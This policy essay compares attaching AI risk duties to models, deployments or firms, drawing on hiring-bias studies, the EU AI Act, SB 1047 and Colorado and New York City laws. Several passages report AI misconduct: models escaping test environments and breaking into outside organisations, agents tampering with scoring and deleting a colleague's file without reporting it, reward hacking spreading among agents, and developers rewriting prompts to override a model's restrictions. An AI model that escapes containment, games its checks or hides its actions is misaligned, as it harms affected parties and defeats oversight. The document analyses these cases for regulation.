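# Should AI risk duties attach to the model, the deployment or the firm?

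## What a risk duty can attach to

An AI risk duty is a legal obligation to identify, assess or reduce harm that artificial intelligence may cause. Legislators have attached such duties to at least three things: models, AI systems used for particular purposes, and companies. The European Union's AI Act places some duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, also called foundation models, which others can adapt to many tasks. The act sets different duties for AI systems used for sensitive purposes such as recruitment. United States securities law applies to the company as a whole, so a firm registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose its material risks, including those from AI, whichever product they come from.

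The choice matters mainly because several companies are usually involved in building, selling and using an AI product, and each sees and controls a different part.

### One hiring tool, four parties

A tool that screens job applications might involve three companies. A model provider trains a foundation model, a software firm (the downstream developer) builds the screening product on it, and an employer (the deployer) uses the product and turns an applicant away. Real chains are longer. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) lists actors from chip designers and manufacturers, through the firms that supply and label training data, to business users and consumers. One company can also hold several roles. OpenAI, for example, is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot. "Provider" and "deployer" therefore describe what a company does in a given chain, and a law that treats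 them as fixed types of company will not work as intended.

The model provider knows how it trained the model and on what data. If it keeps the model closed, only it can change the weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Those changes reach every hiring tool built on the model. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen models the same instruction and 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in the candidate's name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced candidates with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured Black-sounding names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no significant gap. Only one of the models tested dates from 2023, so the evidence for a general reversal between generations is thin for the earlier one. Still, when a software supplier swaps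 one model for another, it can change the bias of an employer's hiring tool even if the employer changes nothing.

The provider does not know the vacancy, the employer's wording or the pool of applicants, and these details change the result. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added company names, text from public careers pages and instructions such as accepting only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by race and gender, by up to 12%, even though simple anti-bias instructions had seemed to remove such bias in plainer tests. A provider that tested its model only on bare résumés would have missed these differences.

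The downstream developer can change the product's instructions, change what information enters the model, or buy a different model. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 60 Japanese-format résumés, each under male and female names, and found that female names scored 0.162 points higher on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to disregard name and gender made no meaningful difference. Deleting the name removed nearly the whole gap, but GPT-4o then refused 42% of the time because the redaction clashed with its content filter. So the developer had a remedy that worked, at least for bias that runs through the name, but an upstream filter partly blocked it. Karvonen and Marks got more robust results by editing the model's internal workings, which a customer who reaches a closed model over the internet cannot do.

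The employer knows the job, sets the cut-off and sees who gets hired. It can also have a person review the tool's output before a decision is made, but that person may not change many decisions. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés alongside a simulated AI with racial preferences and followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. The employer's most reliable option is to stop using the tool. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues more generally that users understand their own use best but may know nothing of flaws introduced upstream, and that a law placing every duty on one party makes that party liable for things it doesn't know about or control.

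The applicant knows only the outcome and can change only the application. A legal right to an explanation is less helpful when the system combines components from several firms. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) models a hiring tool of this kind. Each firm can examine only its own component and must combine its explanation with those from its suppliers. An explanation lists the score's sensitivity to each feature of the application, meaning how much the score moves when that feature changes slightly. To get the sensitivity of the whole chain, a firm multiplies the sensitivities of the links, so the errors multiply too. If every link overstates its sensitivity by 10%, two links overstate the total by 21% and five links by 61%. The paper proves that the bound on the error of the final explanation grows exponentially with the length of the chain. In its simulations with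 small neural networks, applicants who followed the chain's explanation had to make larger changes to their applications to reverse the decision than applicants with an explanation of the whole system. These simulations are useful evidence of the direction of the effect, but not of its size in real products.

The applicant also can't easily tell who was at fault for the rejection. Hopkins and Klyman (2025) argue in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains lack the modularity that lets a manufacturer trace a failure to one part and replace it. Applicants have sued anyway, and one defendant is Workday, a software firm in the middle of the supply chain. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The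 ruling does not settle whether the claims are right.

### Model, system, deployment, firm

"The AI" is too vague a term for a legal duty. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed definitions in academic papers and in more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that many did not clearly separate models from systems. It proposes that a model consists of trained parameters plus their architecture, which specifies how a computer applies those parameters to an input. A system is one or more models plus an interface that takes inputs and delivers outputs, along with configuration and other components. A deployment is the use of a system for a particular purpose in a particular setting, so a hiring tool used in a bank and in a hospital counts as two deployments. The firm is the company behind any of these, including practices that are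 not part of any model, such as how it vets staff and who approves a release.

Under this definition, the model does not include the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before every exchange) or a database that the system searches for relevant text. A small trained adapter added to an otherwise unchanged model is part of the model. Whether input and output filters are part of it depends on whether they contain trained parameters. A software firm that rewrites the hiring tool's instructions has therefore changed the system, but if it trains an adapter on past hiring decisions, it has changed the model and may take on a model provider's duties.

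A Chinese criminal case shows that criminal liability can depend on the distinction between a model and an app built on it. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. Sun and colleagues recount the developers' argument that the capacity for sexual content was inherent in the model and that their app merely exposed it. The court focused on what the developers had added. It found that they had written and altered system prompts to break through the model's moral restrictions, according to the *Yangtse Evening Post*'s report on the appeal (扬子晚报, 2026). In a police sample of 12,495 chats by paying users, 3,618 were obscene. On 3 December 2026 the appeal court changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene material but left the sentences unchanged,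 at four years for one developer and eighteen months for the other.

Both accounts of the cause are true, because the model could produce the material and the prompt made it do so at scale. A definition can establish that the developers changed the system and did not change the model, but not whether the model was fit to supply if a rewritten prompt could overcome its restraints. A duty on model providers would have to address that second question.

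Companies' own labels don't help distinguish the model from the deployment. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and has used "system card" since GPT-4, while Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers product-level safety filters. Passing a test with those filters on is weak evidence of how the same weights will behave with another company's prompt.

### Four choices inside one question

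The question of whether duties should attach to the model, the deployment or the firm combines four questions: what fact triggers the duty, who must carry it out, what they must assess, and what an inspector looks at to decide whether they have complied.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, pull the first of these, the trigger, apart from the substance of a law. The rest come apart just as easily. Three invented rules show how:

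| | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Using AI to screen job applicants | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations |
| Who bears the duty | Model provider | Employer | Model provider |
| What they must assess | That model's dangerous capabilities | Rejection rates by sex and race | All the company's risky activities, including security and staff vetting |
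| What an inspector checks | Test results | Hiring records | Staff interviews, access logs, records of decisions |

Rules A and C have the same trigger and duty-bearer, but they would affect the company quite differently. Rule C follows a hybrid that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, in which one sufficiently large model brings the whole developer under supervision. They would prefer a trigger based on the company itself, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They accept the hybrid as a possible intermediate step but warn that it keeps some of the characteristic drawbacks of a model trigger.

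As the second row implies, every AI duty falls on a company or a person, because nobody can fine a model or a deployment. The usual labels obscure this, but "model-based" regulation also regulates firms. The camps disagree about which firms a law should pick out and how much of their activity it should cover. A good objection to one row may therefore not apply to the others. If training compute is a poor guide to danger, that counts against the trigger in Rule C but doesn't settle whether staff vetting should be inspected.

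*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises starting from the outcome a policy is meant to achieve and deriving the threshold from it, whether that threshold counts computation or users. The number of applicants a tool screens is a sensible trigger for discrimination in hiring, but the number of users is a poor trigger for a model that could help someone build a weapon, since a single user may be enough to cause the harm.

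### Documents, conduct, harm

The fourth row, what an inspector checks, determines how easily a company can comply only on paper. A risk duty is meant to work in three steps: a company produces a document, its conduct changes, and harm decreases. But a company can produce the document without changing its conduct, or change its conduct without reducing harm.

Suppose the software firm behind the hiring tool writes an assessment that accurately identifies gender bias as a risk and promises to instruct the model to ignore gender. The firm then adds the instruction. The evidence from Hoffstedde and colleagues suggests that the scores would barely change. An inspector who read the assessment, or even confirmed that the instruction was in place, would pass a tool that treats applicants much as it did before.

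Securities filings offer a large test of the first step. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched AI incidents to the filings of the companies that had provided or deployed the systems. In half of the 1,901 incidents with filings from both before and after, the company disclosed that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next filing. Only 1% of incidents led to a revision that referred to the specific technology, product or harm. Even a general warning about the right type of risk counted as disclosure. Companies had disclosed the risk type beforehand in 58% of incidents where they provided the system, and in 24% where they only deployed it. Deployers may know less, although a few large companies account for most of the disclosures.

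Requiring companies to disclose more does not necessarily make their disclosures more informative. Allmendinger and colleagues cite earlier research which found that companies' statements about cybersecurity risk were associated with later breaches. That link weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to disclose cyber risks regardless of their actual exposure.

As for the second step, the changes in conduct described by Allmendinger and colleagues followed pressure from courts, regulators or the press. Meta, for example, shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. But disclosure does sometimes precede a fall in harm. Allmendinger and colleagues also cite a study of US mines, where injuries fell after operators had to publish their safety records in financial filings.

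To credit a law with such a fall, one needs an estimate of what would have happened without it. The method that recurs in this field is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group the law covers with the change in a similar group it does not. Suppose a law obliges large employers, but not small ones, to audit their hiring tools. Before the law, large employers wrongly reject 50 of every 1,000 applicants, and afterwards 38. Small employers go from 40 to 34 over the same period. The estimated effect is

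(38 − 50) − (34 − 40) = −12 − (−6) = −6.

Wrongful rejections fell by twelve per 1,000, but six of those presumably had a cause other than the law, such as a better model from the provider, since small employers, which the law didn't cover, also improved by six. A simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute the whole drop to the law.

The estimate assumes that, without the law, the large employers would also have improved by six, which nobody can check directly. AI supply chains can distort the estimate in two ways. Large and small employers may buy different models, so that an update reaches only one group. Or the software firm may rework its product for all customers because its large ones demand it. Small employers then improve because of the law too, and subtracting their improvement removes part of the law's effect from the estimate. The method also covers only the outcome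 it is applied to, so if that is published policies, it estimates the law's effect on published policies.

Few AI duties are old enough for this kind of comparison, but laws on forced labour and other supply-chain abuses have placed duties on whole companies for more than a decade. They share the central difficulty of the hiring tool, because a company must answer for harm at suppliers whose work it can only partly see and control.

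## Duties that attach to the model

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on a model provider once one of its models has been trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Regulators call this kind of trigger a compute threshold. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a similar threshold of 10^26 operations, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

A provider can estimate its own figure on the back of an envelope. For most language models, training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the weights) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

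6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25.

That is nearly four times the EU threshold and well under half of California's. Compute is appealing as a trigger mainly because the provider can calculate it before training starts and nobody has to test the model.

The figure measures the computation used to train a model, though, which is only an indirect measure of what the model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research had found models above 10^26 operations especially likely to be capable of causing a catastrophe. Most supporters of SB 1047 defended the threshold as a rough way to identify the generation of models after GPT-4.

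### From threshold to fine

Some EU duties apply to every general-purpose model. The provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). If training a model takes more than 10^25 operations, the AI Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and a longer process begins.

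The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it. The provider may argue that its model is an exception. Unless the Commission accepts this, the provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

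The act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025. Signing is voluntary, and a company can try to show compliance some other way. A signatory writes down how much risk it will accept, then assesses each model for four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Before release, it sends the Commission's AI Office a report with the results and its reasons for going ahead. Each company largely sets its own limits, so two companies could both follow the code even if one released a much more dangerous model than the other.

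After that, the AI Office can demand documents, evaluate the model itself, order corrective measures and impose fines (Yicai 第一财经, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026). The Commission can also keep a model off the European market.

SB 1047 would have relied more on the courts. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, it would mainly have required developers to submit safety plans for preventing "critical harms" and to take reasonable care to avoid them. Critical harms were certain outcomes with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. If a developer breached its duty of care and a critical harm resulted, the state's attorney general could have sued for damages.

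Legislators later amended the bill's trigger to also require that the computation used in training cost more than $100 million. Critics had expected falling prices to bring more and more ordinary models under the bill. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million when the law takes effect, and that the price halves every two years. After four years the same training run costs $25 million, and the law no longer covers it. A developer would then need 4 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million. The cost test therefore raises the threshold automatically as hardware gets cheaper. But the test does not help when developers get the same capability from less computation, because the law stops covering those models too.

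In his veto message, Newsom objected to the bill's trigger. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as large ones, and that the trigger did not depend on whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff at the time, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

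The first cases come from two incidents that summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, Yicai reports. The Commission has since opened channels for complaints from the public and from downstream companies, and for whistleblowers.

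Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarises in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the first requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. One question was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response.

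By 6 December the Commission had still not opened a formal investigation. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that the Commission was preparing to open one into each company in December or possibly January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), a spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

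The Commission may also lose on the law. The act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, so legal experts doubt that it applies to them. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the doubters are right, the act has least force while a model is still inside the company, which is also when dangerous behaviour may first appear. (Internal deployment, where a company uses its own unreleased model, raises a similar problem and is one of the main arguments for duties on the firm.)

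So far, enforcement has mostly produced documents. The November questions about changes in practice come closest to addressing conduct, but the companies supply the answers themselves. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others complain that the act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including the compute figures.

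The complaint seems right about the trigger. A provider that understated its training compute could avoid the whole process, and the AI Office would have little to check the number against.

### The case for regulating the model

Very few companies can train a frontier model. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten in the United States, and each system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A small office can identify all of these companies, whereas a rule on uses has to reach every business that adopts AI. A careful evaluation also costs little compared with the training run.

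The provider can also address the risk before anyone else, because it has the model first. Before release, it can retrain, restrict or withhold the model. It loses some of these options after release; for example, it cannot take back weights it has published.

Some properties arise in training, and users cannot see them. Ball and Ramakrishnan oppose model triggers, but they make this point well when they argue against regulating uses. If a model tends to deceive people, the tendency was probably there before any customer used it, and customers have little ability to detect or correct it. Customers may even be the victims, and a rule for users makes little sense when the danger is that the model will blackmail or defraud them. An employer can count how many women its hiring tool rejects, but it has no practical way to find out whether the underlying model behaves well only when it appears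 to be under test.

### Models from one company can differ widely

Recent tests suggest that models from the same company can differ in risk, so a regulator may need to assess individual models rather than only the company.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security firm launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries that the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The firm keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 environments, with five runs of each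 variant, and gives the cheating rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The cheating rates of Google DeepMind's models differ widely. By contrast, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) instead tested a capability, namely whether three OpenAI models could break into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not apply to the public products. The scores come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

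| Company | What the test counted | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Runs in which the agent cheated | Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%; Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%; Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
| Anthropic | Runs in which the agent cheated | Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%; Claude Opus 5.5 4.1% |
| OpenAI | Successful attacks on the network | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra 11, with the 12th cut short by an unrelated fault; GPT-5.6 Sol none |

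The largest gaps here are between model generations, so they partly reflect progress over time. Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen are a fairer comparison, with a gap of a little over twofold. Cheating is also hard to count. In its own work on cheating, AISI uses an automated monitor that may miss cases, and it treats its rates as lower bounds.

The company matters too. According to Faisal, the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a regulator who knew only the developer's name could have made a decent guess about how much a model cheated.

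These results support a duty to test each model, but they give much weaker support for using training compute to decide which models to test. A law that applied to companies based on their spending could also require them to test every model they release. That law would cover Gemini 3.8 Flash no matter how little compute was used to train it.

### Where the threshold misses the risk

In September 2024, the month of Newsom's veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan base much of their critique on o1. Models of this type reliably do better on many tasks when given more computing power at run time, which a training threshold does not count.

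Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU line. Generating one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10^11. A short answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 2 × 10^14 operations, and a long chain of reasoning with 100,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^16. The long chain uses a hundred times as much computation and may produce much better results, but the figure that matters in law is still the 9 × 10^24 operations used in training.

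A compute threshold can also miss dangerous small models. OpenAI released o1-mini alongside o1, and it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both. OpenAI did not publish the training compute of these models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unlikely that the mini versions passed 10^26 operations. As companies train larger models, a fixed threshold also covers more models that are no longer near the frontier, which can draw regulators' attention away from the ones that matter.

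Several models can also be riskier together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask why hundreds of mini models working in parallel should worry a regulator less than one large model. They also imagine a developer with two models. One is a very capable agent that has no unpublished data on biological threats, and the other is weak but has some. Testing either model alone might reveal nothing alarming.

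There is now experimental evidence that AI agents behave differently in groups than alone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents rarely cheated when working alone, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject one. The habit carried over to new tasks, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

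The experiments show that an evaluator who tests one agent at a time can badly underestimate how often a team will cheat. They involved powerful models gaming automated checks, so they do not show that a large group of small models becomes dangerous. A model-level duty could require the provider to test groups of agents, but the provider would have to guess which groups its customers will build.

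#### What counts as training, and as a new model

The threshold is also harder to apply than it looks, because a model's total compute depends on how much training follows pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. When legislators first proposed compute thresholds, pretraining used about 99% of training compute. By 2025, observers estimated that later training used 10 to 20%. Suppose pretraining takes 9 × 10^24 operations. If later training makes up 1% of the total, the total is about 9.1 × 10^24 and the model stays below the EU threshold. If it makes up 20%, the total is 9 × 10^24 / 0.8 ≈ 1.13 × 10^25 and the model exceeds the threshold.

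A recital to the AI Act partly settles what counts as training compute by including pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Ball and Ramakrishnan list harder cases. A training run may fail and restart from an earlier point, and it is unclear whether the repeated work counts twice. A model might keep learning after release. A model above the threshold might also invent a more efficient design, which the company then uses to train a successor that stays below it. One could write a rule for each case, but US states might write different rules, and the same model could then be covered in one state and exempt in another. Companies would also have a reason to keep their totals just under the threshold, and regulators would have to spend time auditing training records that may reveal little about safety.

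It also isn't obvious when an updated model becomes a new one. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as the same one from the start of its large pretraining run through the provider's later work on it. (A separate rule covers when another company that modifies the model becomes a provider.) Treating updates as the same model prevents a company from escaping its duties by changing a version number, but it means that what is legally one model can behave very differently from one month to the next. Further training might, for example, cut the share of runs in which a model cheats from 40% to 5%, and an evaluation done before that training would no longer describe how the model behaves.

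#### The incentive not to look

An alternative is to trigger duties when a model is found to have dangerous properties, for example when tests show that it can help build a weapon or tends to deceive its developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would reward companies for not testing. Suppose a provider thinks there is a 10% chance that a test will find a dangerous property, and that the resulting duties would cost $50 million. Running the test then adds an expected legal cost of $5 million, which the provider can avoid by skipping it. The public would lose the most, because it relies heavily on developers' own research to learn what these systems can do.

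This is a strong objection to capability triggers, but it favours compute thresholds, because the duty begins whether or not the provider has looked for danger. A trigger based on company spending has the same advantage. Neither fully removes the incentive to avoid finding danger, because a provider that must evaluate its model still has less to fix and explain if it chooses easy tests. Outside evaluation helps with that, which is one reason the Commission's questions about external evaluators matter.

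### How far the replies go

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of this criticism and argue that the threshold is only a first filter. Even Ball and Ramakrishnan grant that the law often uses proxies. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but often necessary.

The reply works better for false positives than for false negatives. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and the threshold selects 20 models, including 7 of the dangerous ones. Evaluation can then clear the 13 harmless models, at some cost. But the 3 dangerous models below the threshold are never evaluated, so more careful evaluation would not find them.

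The AI Act partly answers the objection about small models by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission can consider benchmark results, the number of business users and other criteria. But someone has to notice the model first. The office responsible learned of the Hugging Face breach from a blog post, so it may not notice such a model in time.

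A second reply is that regulators can update the threshold. The Commission can change both the number and the accompanying indicators, and SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise its definition from 2027. Bommasani and colleagues want this kind of flexibility, including the power to replace a metric that no longer works. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that it will be enough. If run-time reasoning and new training methods keep weakening the link between training compute and danger, compute will still be a poor proxy even if regulators adjust the number every year. Nobody has yet devised a better proxy based on the model, so the power to replace the metric, though worth having, is of little use for now.

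Bommasani and colleagues distinguish thresholds based on the developer (such as its number of employees), cost (such as training compute), the model's measured properties (such as its results in risk evaluations) and its impact (such as its number of users). They consider compute the most attractive cost measure for now, but think it works best in combination with other measures. They are sceptical of generic measures of company size, though that criticism applies less to a trigger based on spending on AI research.

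A company's spending and planned compute are known before training, test results come during or after it, and user numbers come only after release. A law against catastrophic misuse can hardly depend on user numbers, since they come so late. Discrimination in hiring depends on the employer's instructions and the pool of applicants, so the early figures are almost useless for assessing it, and the relevant facts exist only once somebody uses the model.

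## Duties that attach to the deployment

Legislators who regulate deployments list the uses of AI they consider risky, and an organisation takes on duties when it uses AI in one of those ways. Hiring is on most such lists. An employer that screens applicants with a language model has the same duties whether the model took 10^22 or 10^26 operations to train, and it has none of them if it uses the model only to write a newsletter.

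The deployer typically has to assess the risks, assign someone to oversee the system, inform the people it affects and keep records. The EU's AI Act and Colorado's 2024 AI Act both took this approach, but by December 2026 neither set of deployer duties had applied to any hiring decision, because the EU had postponed its version and Colorado had repealed its own. The best evidence therefore comes from New York City's narrower law on hiring tools, which has been in force since July 2023.

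### An employer's duties under the EU act

The uses listed as "high-risk" in the AI Act include recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. A system with a listed purpose can be exempt if it does something minor, such as a narrow procedural task, but not if it profiles people, which means automatically evaluating their personal characteristics. A tool that scores applicants would therefore normally count as high-risk.

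Article 26 requires an employer, as the deployer, to follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If the employer controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the tool, and if the tool appears to endanger people's safety or rights, it must suspend it and alert the supplier and the authorities. It must also keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months and tell applicants that a high-risk system is used to help make decisions about them.

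Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess in writing, before first use, how a system will affect fundamental rights. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom this will affect, what harm could follow and what they will do if it does. The duty covers only public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer does not have to write this assessment, though data protection law may require a separate one. The act therefore relies mostly on oversight and monitoring for the hiring tool.

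These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the state's AI Act in May 2024. It covered AI that made, or was a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people's jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes the Act's core as a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers, together with annual impact assessments. Legislators postponed the start date from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Then, on 14 May 2026, Polis signed a replacement, so the original never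 took effect.

The replacement drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compares what is left to the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, the federal law that lets Americans see and dispute their credit reports. The signed text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), requires an employer to post a notice that it uses such a tool. Within thirty days of rejecting an applicant, the employer must explain the decision and the tool's role in plain language. If the applicant asks, it must explain how to correct wrong personal data and offer a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". It must also keep records for three years.

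The law defines human review strictly. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must look at the relevant primary evidence, and must not default to the tool's output. The last condition matters because people in the experiment followed a biased system's recommendations up to 90% of the time. It is also hard to check, since a reviewer who agrees with the tool in 98 of 100 cases may be deferring to it, or the tool may usually be right. An employer could find out by having some reviewers decide before they see the output, but the law does not specifically require this.

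The new law is weakest on discrimination against groups. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. A rejected woman cannot see that pattern in her own letter. She can have a wrong graduation date corrected, but the law exempts scores and predictions from correction. The employer would naturally have looked for the gap in an impact assessment, but now has no duty under this law to look for it. Ordinary discrimination law still applies in full, and complying with the new law is no defence to a discrimination claim.

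Enforcement may be light. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company sixty days to fix a fixable problem. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) reports that the attorney general's office has also said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, complains that this promise is not binding and asks that the duties start no sooner than twelve months after the final rules.

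The duties in Colorado's new law start on 1 January 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a pending legal challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, might delay them. The date had not changed by 20 November, when *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compared the law with California's new rules on automated decisions, which start the same day.

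### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's law requires an employer that uses a covered hiring tool to have an independent auditor test the tool for sex and race bias every year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

To calculate a group's impact ratio, the auditor divides the share of that group the tool selects by the share for the most selected group. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The city law sets no minimum, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

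#### Which employers the law covers

The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose an employer bases 30% of its decision on the tool's score, 40% on an interview and 30% on a work sample. A person who understands the score weighs everything and can overrule it. The three American regimes treat this employer differently:

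| Rules | When they cover a tool | This employer |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | The output is the only factor, outweighs every other factor or overrules other conclusions | Not covered |
| Colorado, from 2027 | The output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome | Covered |
| California, from 2027 | The output replaces human decision-making | Not covered |

If the employer raised the tool's share to 50%, the city law would apply, but nobody outside the company would see the change. Two employers can use identical software on the same applicants and have different duties.

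California's rules also depend on the company. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they apply only to businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. Even a rule about uses may therefore apply only to certain firms.

#### What 391 employers published

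For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for the documents the law requires. The students acted as job seekers in October and November 2023, a few months after the law took effect. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything.

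Of 391 employers, 18 had posted a bias audit, 13 had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both. Among the 267 that were hiring in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

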